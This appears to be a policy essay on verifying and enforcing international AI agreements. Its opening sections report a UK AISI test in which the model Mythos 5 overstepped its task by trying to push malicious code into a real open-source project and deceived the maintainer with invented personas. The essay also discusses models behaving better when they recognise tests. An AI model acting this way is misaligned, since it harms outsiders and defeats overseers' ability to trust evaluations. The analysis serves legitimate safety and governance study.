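In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a practice network, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. These runs produced the 19 unauthorised actions that Schwab and colleagues cite. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, without being told to, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

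Mythos 5 also overcame obstacles that the Fudan systems never faced. It got around the checks on opening an online account, according to the small news site Bot Mutiny's coverage of the later investigations, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). UK AISI also reported that one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. None of this was self-replication, but a system would need similar skills to replicate outside a laboratory. The low ratings of 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

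Anthropic and the institute, a government body, shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts. When the incident became public in August, Anthropic said it "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In October, after studying the transcripts, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute also called the incident serious. Both agreed on what had happened and that it was bad, but they classified it differently.

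Anthropic graded the incident for overreach, meaning that the model exceeded the limits of its task, and for dishonesty. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic judged it about as severe as an incident in another test, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Anthropic considered the overreach in the UK case somewhat milder, because the model had tried permitted methods first and an error in the instructions had made success "very difficult, if not impossible". It considered the dishonesty worse, and said it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way.

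UK AISI gave the faulty instructions less weight than Anthropic did. It accepted that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking limits, but noted that some agents with correct instructions had behaved in the same way. The two assessments differed partly because Anthropic's grading concentrated on a single run. UK AISI's October analysis treated the episode as a failure of alignment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

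### Whether the model had reason to think its targets were fictional

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated characters in the exercise. If that was a reasonable mistake, the episode would look more like an accident than a violation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute by replaying the incident without internet access. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the responses, or asked it questions about the situation.

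With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This makes it unlikely that the model attacked by honest mistake, although the researchers relied on its own answers and written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

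Different starting points explain most of the conflict between the institute's result and Anthropic's more favourable one. According to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic started replays early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When Anthropic started replays in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2 percent of them, and in 5 percent when the edits showed that the developers were real.

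Anthropic's tentative explanation is "momentum", a tendency for the model to continue an attack once it has begun. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The two explanations are compatible, and neither changes the finding that the model attacked a real project. They could affect the response, because a fault in training may need a different remedy from a tendency to persist with a bad plan.

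### Whether newer models are safer

There is less agreement about the models that followed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the institute and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, but the institute's position is that it cannot tell.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. In Anthropic's own simulations, however, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

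| Test | What it counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% | 0.3% |
| Replays from early in the incident, reported by Bot Mutiny | Beginning the attack | 83% | Between 0% and 13% |
| Anthropic's simulations, reported by eWeek | Severely harmful actions | About 80% | About 30% |

All three tests show an improvement, but a regulator would draw very different conclusions from them about whether Mythos 5.1 is safe enough. The institute found that Mythos 5.1 almost never launched an attack in the simulated exercises, but often continued one when placed in the middle of the July incident. In its system card, the technical document published with a model, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 better than Mythos 5 on an automated audit of misbehaviour, but slightly worse than Opus 5.

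Some of the apparent improvement may have occurred only because newer Anthropic models recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra may have the opposite problem, behaving worse because it treated the exercise as fake. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. OpenAI could fairly object that an attack on people the model treats as imaginary is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But Mythos 5 had also described its targets as imaginary, and they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output states that nothing is real.

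### Whose violation it was

The testers were partly responsible for the July incident. They had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI acknowledged that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished the case from others in which agents escaped containment or testers connected them to the internet by accident, but he thought all the cases lacked monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but also thought it should have had dedicated monitoring.

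If the maintainer's government had complained, it might have blamed Anthropic for the model, Britain for the test, or both. The Beijing red lines would not have helped it much. The line on cyberattacks covers seriously harmful ones, and this attack failed. Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer programmer, but the line on deception covers only designers and regulators. Only a broad reading of the list would make this conduct a violation, although both Anthropic and the British government's testers considered it serious.

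### What a shared test protocol could settle

A protocol could specify the tools a model gets, where a replay starts, the instructions, and the definition of success. Running the same models through it would show how much of the difference between the Fudan and British verdicts came from the models and how much from the method. The protocol would also stop each side from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results.

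It could also set the number of trials, which should depend on whether the rule forbids a capability or a behaviour. One success in ten trials is enough to show that a system can replicate, but ten trials will usually miss a rare behaviour. If a model attacks in 0.3 percent of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated exercises, it has a 97 percent chance of completing ten trials without attacking.

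However, a protocol would not remove the uncertainty caused by models recognising tests. Publishing one could make this worse, because descriptions of it may end up in later models' training data. Inspectors would also need access to models. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's testing before release, although the institute later obtained results for it. If a British government body cannot be sure of access to models from an American company with which it had just investigated an incident, access will be harder to secure between rival states.

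The remaining disputes are about what the rule should say. Governments would have to decide whether replication on command is a violation, whether success in an undefended laboratory counts, whether a failed attack is as serious as a harmful one, and what failure rate they will tolerate. They cannot leave these choices to the technicians who write the test protocol, because the protocol will contain an answer to each. For example, a protocol that lets testers order a model to replicate treats the capability itself as the danger. A state that wants to forbid only unprompted replication would have good reason to reject the resulting verdict, even if it accepted every measurement.

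## Models and laboratory games of enforcing a disputed rule

A government that rejects a ruling against one of its AI systems may honestly disagree or be covering up a violation, and its treaty partners often cannot tell which. Punishment can deter cheating, but it doesn't settle an honest dispute and may end the agreement. Scholars of older treaties have therefore argued at length about how often apparent violations are deliberate.

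### Honest disputes and deliberate cheating

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attribute many apparent violations to ambiguous wording, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They treat these causes as defences in the legal sense, meaning that no violation has occurred if the other parties accept the excuse.

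Chayes and Chayes draw their evidence on ambiguity largely from the Cold War. The United States accused the Soviet Union every year of breaking arms control treaties, and they consider all the accusations contestable except one, about a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required radars of this kind to be on the periphery of the country. The Soviet Union had already put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. If they were right, leaving the meaning of "periphery" unsettled led to a much clearer violation.

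The United States also relied on its own reading of that treaty. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test of a planned space-based missile defence against intricate internal rules and concluded that the tests were allowed. The rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI developer that clears its own model using unpublished tests asks foreign governments for similar trust.

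Governments' limited capacity to keep their promises is also likely to matter for AI. Any government can keep a promise not to explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments do so. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to keep because it depends on what power stations and drivers do. Most AI norms are more like the sulphur dioxide promise, since private companies build and run the systems.

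Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. States mostly sign treaties they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

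Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

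The history of arms control gives their argument some support. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying with it was not very hard. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was stricter, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but these violations concerned weight, which each navy knew for its own ships.

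For AI, the two arguments probably apply to different norms. A norm against helping with nerve agents is shallow in this sense because few companies would lose much revenue by refusing, and most disputes about it may well be honest. A norm that stopped companies from automating AI research would be deep, so it would need credible penalties. Ambiguity would then be more dangerous because the penalties could also fall on states that had complied.

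World trade rules deal with both problems. Under the old system, either party to a dispute could block a panel's ruling. When governments agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s, they made rulings stand unless every member voted to reject them, and made retaliation automatic if the offender neither stopped nor provided compensation. Downs and colleagues present this as evidence that deep cooperation needs enforcement. It is equally good evidence that states want a way to settle disagreement over whether a rule was broken before they accept harsh penalties.

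### Bargaining over which rule to enforce

Stronger enforcement can also make it harder to agree on a rule. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states choosing between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree over which is better. They hold out until one gives in, and then each is tempted to cheat on the chosen deal. A state that expects the deal to last has more to gain by holding out for the one it prefers.

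In the model, if neither state gives in at once, the expected delay before agreement is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the values of the two deals to the first state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. The discount rate r measures how much less the states care about next year than about this one. Suppose each state loses 0.2 a year and r is 5 percent. The expected delay is then about 3.3 years if the deals differ by 0.2, and 8 years if they differ by 0.4. Halving the discount rate, so that the states care more about the future, doubles both delays.

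If states expect that nobody could enforce either of two proposed deals, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and one may concede at any time without intending to comply. Quick agreement on a voluntary AI declaration is therefore weak evidence that governments agree about the danger. Conversely, a government may start to dispute a rule's details only when it begins to believe that others will enforce it. The disagreement is then partly a result of expected enforcement rather than an independent obstacle to enforcement.

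Fearon's argument also supports temporary deals. Each side has less reason to hold out for better terms on a compute threshold that expires after two years than on a permanent one. However, a side that cheats on a temporary deal also has less future cooperation to lose.

However, the model assumes that both states want a deal. It fits two governments that fear the same kind of AI system but prefer limits that suit their own companies. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may prefer no deal at all, so the model doesn't apply to it. Fearon also allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can often agree on something in between.

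### When compliance looks like a violation

According to the political scientist Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has been the main influence on studies of international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this game, two states repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement. Each would gain by cheating in any one round, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. A simple example shows how much damage disagreement over whether a state complied can do.

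Suppose each state gets 3 points in a round if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. Both states follow the harshest possible policy, which is to stop complying forever after the first violation.

If nobody ever makes a mistake, complying is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. Cheating is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 14 in total with the same discounting, so both states comply.

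Now suppose that both states comply, but in each round there is a probability e that one wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. The agreement then collapses, and the future is worth only 10 points to each. The value of complying, V, is this round's 3 points plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − e) × V + e × 10], so V = (3 + 9e) / (0.1 + 0.9e)

If the chance of a mistake in each round, e, is 10 percent, V falls from 30 to about 20.5. Complying still earns more than cheating, but the agreement has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten rounds, even if neither state cheats. When e reaches about 0.44, V equals the 14 points from cheating, and above that neither state has a reason to comply.

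Milder punishment reduces the damage from a mistake. If the states stop complying for only two rounds, they lose two rounds of compliance after a mistake instead of all future compliance. But milder punishment also deters cheating less, because a state that really cheats also faces only two rounds of punishment.

| Chance of misreading compliance | Permanent punishment: comply / cheat | Two-round punishment: comply / cheat |
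|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 30.0 / 28.6 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 / 14.0 | 27.1 / 26.5 |
| 0.3 | 15.4 / 14.0 | 23.2 / 23.6 |

With a 10 percent chance of a mistake, the milder policy makes the agreement worth much more, but complying beats cheating by only 0.6 points instead of 6.5. If the reward for cheating rose from 5 points to 6, a two-round punishment would no longer be enough, while a permanent one still would. Downs and colleagues describe this problem with deep agreements. Frequent mistakes cause a similar problem. With a 30 percent chance of a mistake, the agreement is so fragile that a state gives up less by breaking it. The two-round punishment then fails, and the shortest punishment that works lasts four rounds.

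The states might also overlook real cheating, with probability m. If they punish permanently, complying is better for a state than cheating as long as m + 2e is no more than about 0.89, where e is the probability of misreading compliance as cheating. False accusations therefore weaken the incentive to comply twice as much as equally likely missed violations. If the states never made false accusations, they would need to catch only one violation in nine. If they misread compliance a fifth of the time, they would need to catch about half. Sharing evidence could reduce both errors, although it might also reveal military or commercial secrets.

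In this example mistakes are random, as they might be if inspectors sometimes misread ambiguous logs. Disagreement over the rule is more predictable. Suppose country A regularly orders its models to replicate in a laboratory, and country B considers every such test a violation. Country A is then almost certain to be accused if it runs the tests, but it knows it can avoid this by stopping them. Even if stopping cut its payoff from 3 points a round to 1.5, complying would be worth 15 points, slightly more than cheating. A stable and well-known disagreement may therefore do less damage than one that keeps producing surprises, as disputes about new AI models tend to do.

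The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong game for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first describe the race to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma, giving a state 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then argue that this model is wrong because racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and winning may not bring the expected dominance. If each state does better when both hold back than when it races alone, neither needs the threat of punishment, only confidence that the other will also hold back.

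Two governments may disagree about which of these games they are playing. A government has little to gain by cheating if it expects to lose control of advanced AI, but a lot if it considers this far-fetched. The first government thinks an agreement needs only to provide reassurance, but the agreement will fail unless it also includes penalties strong enough to deter the second. Disagreement over the hazard can therefore weaken compliance even when the treaty is perfectly clear and each side can see everything the other does.

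### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation have tested how people behave when they know a danger exists but not where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and split them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of a game. They did not tell the students that the game was about the climate.

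Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, then decided how many chips to buy. A player who bought an equal share of 15 chips spent €6 and got back €0.75 from them, which was well worth it if the others did the same, because everyone then avoided the €15 loss.

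The other versions made the damage uncertain (anywhere from €10 to €20), the danger point uncertain (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), or both. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested narrower ranges for the danger point. It reports on 500 students in five versions, two of which match results from the first study and probably reuse its groups. The table combines the two studies.

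| Danger point (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the danger point sharply reduced cooperation. When the range of possible danger points was widest, groups bought about 77 chips on average, compared with about 151 when they knew the danger point. They announced higher targets than before, about 166 chips, but bought only half as many. Players said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. The game therefore suggests that governments that accept a danger but don't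 know where it begins will declare ambitious targets and then take weak action.

Cooperation fell abruptly when the range widened from 145–155 to 140–160. In the narrower range, even the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. The model behind the experiment predicts this abrupt change. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the danger point could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of twenty, it is worth only €0.75. The chip is worth less than it costs once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. For AI, this would mean that research that narrows the uncertainty about dangerous capabilities may have little effect on cooperation until the uncertainty falls below a threshold.

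The result about damage is encouraging for AI governance, because governments may never agree on how many people a loss of control would harm. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was worth avoiding, so no player was in the position of a government that expects almost no harm.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect stand-in for disagreement. The players all knew the same range and the same odds, whereas governments that disagree may each be confident of a different answer. Suppose five of the ten players are sure the danger point is 120 chips and the other five are sure it is 180. The first five would each stop at an equal share of 12. Even if the others each bought the maximum of 20, the group would reach only 160, so the five who believe it is 180 would see no point in buying. The first five could then buy at most 100 chips between them, short of the 120 they think necessary,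 and cooperation would collapse even though nobody felt uncertain. Neither experiment tested this case, and real players might compromise or persuade one another.

A review of the experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A debatable red line on AI capabilities could therefore encourage more caution than a general warning that risk rises with capability.

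The players were students who played one real round for small sums, with equal resources and no rivalry. They also could not punish one another, so the experiments show how well fear of the danger substitutes for enforcement. It does so poorly when nobody knows where the danger is, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that states then need other penalties, such as trade restrictions. States can tie a trade restriction to an agreed number even if nobody is sure the number is right.

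### The unilateralist's curse

In the models and games so far, states have had to act together to avoid a danger. Sabotage and air strikes raise a different problem, because one state can carry them out whatever the others think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one party can act alone, someone will do so too often, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

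In one model, each party's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful and any one party can take it, whether it happens depends on the most favourable estimate. When the harm is as large as the typical error, four parties are enough for about a 50 percent chance that someone acts, even if the errors are unbiased. The chance rises with the number of parties.

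In a hypothetical case, five states independently judge a foreign AI project that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If the project is harmless, each state has a 10 percent chance of wrongly condemning it. If it is dangerous, each has a 60 percent chance of recognising the danger. The chance of an attack on the project depends on how many states must agree.

| States that must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of attacking a dangerous project | Share of attacks that hit a dangerous project |
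|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99% | 21% |
| Two | 8% | 91% | 55% |
| Three | 0.9% | 68% | 90% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% | 99.9% |

If any state may act alone, states stop almost every dangerous project, but nearly four out of five of their attacks hit harmless ones. Requiring three states to agree prevents most of these wrongful attacks but misses about a third of the dangerous projects. Letting any one state act is better than requiring three to agree only if missing a dangerous project does more than about 12 times as much harm as a wrongful attack.

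Someone who expects loss of control to kill millions may think a miss is far more than 12 times as bad as a wrongful attack, even if a wrongful attack could start a war. Requiring two states to agree is a compromise between the two rules, and in this example it is the best rule when a miss is between about 3 and 38 times as bad as a wrongful attack. These ratios also depend on how likely the project is to be dangerous. If that probability were 1 percent instead of 10, letting any one state act would be better than requiring three only if a miss were more than about 129 times as bad as a wrongful attack. Governments that agree on all the evidence about a project may still disagree about this starting probability, and so about the right rule.

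Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. In the bottom row of the table, where all five states must agree, they stop only 8 percent of dangerous projects. The curse is therefore an argument against both letting one state act alone and giving every great power a veto. Restraint looks better if collective authorisation requires a majority than if it requires unanimity.

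The figures depend on the states judging projects independently. But allies share intelligence, and several governments may rely on the same test of a model. If all five states always reached the same verdict, they would attack 10 percent of harmless projects and 60 percent of dangerous ones, however many had to agree.

Partial dependence has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose that all five states adopt a single shared judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise. Letting any one state act then leads to attacks on 25 percent of harmless projects and 79 percent of dangerous ones, while requiring three to agree leads to attacks on 5 percent and 64 percent. The break-even ratio remains about 12, but the choice of rule matters less. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a project is dangerous. When three states must agree, 57 percent of attacks hit a dangerous project, compared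 with 90 percent if the states judge independently. A coalition of three allies that share one source of intelligence may therefore offer much less protection against error than its size suggests. Disagreement can be useful because states that use different tests are less likely to make the same mistake.

The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for all, which is unlikely to hold among rival states. A government could condemn a harmless project because it threatens its own lead, or defend a dangerous one because an ally owns it. Readers of a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, object that the argument depends on this assumption. The post argues that people who defied the majority have often done great good, and that society already discourages them enough. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have done harm in the past, and mention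 Daniel Ellsberg's leak of secret documents on the Vietnam War. But an attack on a data centre leaves less opportunity to reconsider than Ellsberg's leak, which gave others information they could judge for themselves.

States can reduce the unilateralist's curse by pooling their evidence, by voting, or by asking themselves why nobody else has acted. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that negotiation and institutions already restrain the curse in many areas, because states exchange information while they bargain. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare catastrophes, new technologies and poorly regulated fields, and gives future AI as an example of all three. But if only states capable of sabotage vote, the countries that would suffer from a war or a runaway AI system have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a state should vote if it intends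 to act whatever the result.

AI developers are subject to the same curse. If five of them could each build the same dangerous system, and each had an independent 60 percent chance of noticing the danger and stopping, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one went ahead. So even a state that declines to attack a project alone has good reason to want a common rule on what developers may build, and someone able to enforce it.

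## What inspectors could verify

How much verification could reduce false accusations and missed violations in AI depends on what inspectors can observe and how much the inspected state is willing to show them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a scheme for checking rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose a treaty requires states to test every model trained on this scale for its usefulness to weapon-makers, and to hold back any model that fails. Country A begins by declaring its large data centres and what ran on them, including the code, the data and the finished models. The inspectors then have to establish four things:

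1. The declared training run really produced the declared model.
2. That model passes the test.
3. The declared data centres had no chip time left over for a secret training run.
4. Country A has no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent tests of declared models will achieve little if nobody can find a hidden data centre.

### Six layers of verification

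Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it observes | What a rival might learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of the code, data and models each chip ran | Models and code, if someone breaks the security | Some features on sale, but probably not secure against a government |
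| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models and code, if the device has hidden functions | Simple taps could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, plus re-running samples of work | Power use and temperature; whether declared results are reproducible | Little from the sensors; more from the re-run, which needs code and data | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
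| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Secrets outside the agreed subject | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Secrets outside the agreed subject | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages turn up | Potentially anything | In use already; other countries cannot easily check the results |

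Inspectors could get the clearest evidence from the chips themselves. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip keep a record of its work. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test country A's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to country A. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

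Proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would avoid some of these problems by adding a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it exchanges data with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the strongest versions, because tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigning proprietary equipment.

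Some FlexHEG designs would also block forbidden work, so they would enforce rules as well as verify compliance. Whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could abuse it, for example by shutting down a rival's economy in a crisis, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Sensors give a rougher picture of how chips are being used. If country A's chips draw much more power than its declared work should need, some of them may be doing undeclared work. To check that the declared work is genuine, inspectors could rerun random pieces of it on a small group of computers that both sides have secured. Precise accounting might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

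Verification methods that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. But a government could keep the group small and watch it closely, which will become easier as AI does more of the research.

Physical inspection could also begin immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of research first. The survey stresses that access can often make up for missing technology, but this helps only if states are willing to grant that access.

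### Why states refuse inspectors

States have often refused such access because they feared what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal has to make a state's weapons visible enough to reassure its rival without making the state easier to attack, and sometimes no amount of inspection can do both.

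Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspections, the two can reach a deal only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding war or an arms race. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment. k is the cost of trying, and δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.

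Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 8, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, which makes the right side 0.66. If spies detect only 10 percent of secret efforts, the left side is 0.36 and no deal is possible. Inspections that raised the detection rate to 50 percent would bring the left side to just over 1, which is enough. But if the inspectors also learn where to aim an attack, war becomes less damaging for their own government, and S falls from 2 to 1. The left side then drops to 0.52 and the deal fails again. Tougher inspections might detect more cheating, but they could also reduce S further.

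Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which navies could monitor by espionage, although several ships exceeded the weight limit. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

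These governments already believed the weapons were dangerous. AI agreements could fail for the same reason even if every state accepted the same list of unsafe behaviours.

The trade-off may be harsher for AI, because someone who copies a model's files has the model, whereas an inspector can't take away a missile. Inspections could also expose civilian business, since the same data centre may serve ordinary customers and a military project. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general dilemma for technology with civilian and military uses, because states want to limit the military use without giving up the civilian one. Coe and Vaynman's model also makes the optimistic assumption that the watching state may miss cheating but never sees cheating where there is none. With AI, both mistakes are likely.

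Even a friendly inspection can run into the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. However, much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where judgement mattered most, which a rival government would be unlikely to do.

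Confidential Computing might ease the trade-off by releasing only a pass or fail result. That protects country A's secrets, but gives it nothing to examine if it thinks a "fail" is wrong. Other governments couldn't tell whether the test was fair either. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors release more detail in difficult cases, though this would reduce secrecy. The less a test reveals, the more the parties must agree beforehand on what it should measure.

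### Counting and judging

Inspectors can count chips, measure electricity use and add up the operations used to train a model. But to check a model for deception or power seeking, someone has to design a test and decide what the result means. Researchers who tested self-replication disagreed about both.

Counting also exposes less, because a list of data centres is much less sensitive than the models inside them. To verify a cap on the total computing power a state may own, inspectors need only check that the state's list of data centres is complete. To verify a cap on the operations used in one training run, they need to know what the chips were doing, but they still don't have to judge the finished model.

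Inspectors may not need to examine an AI model or its code. One method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* limits the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors would verify by checking the cables. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but very slow links outside the group. The group could then answer users' questions in text but would be of little use in a large training run.

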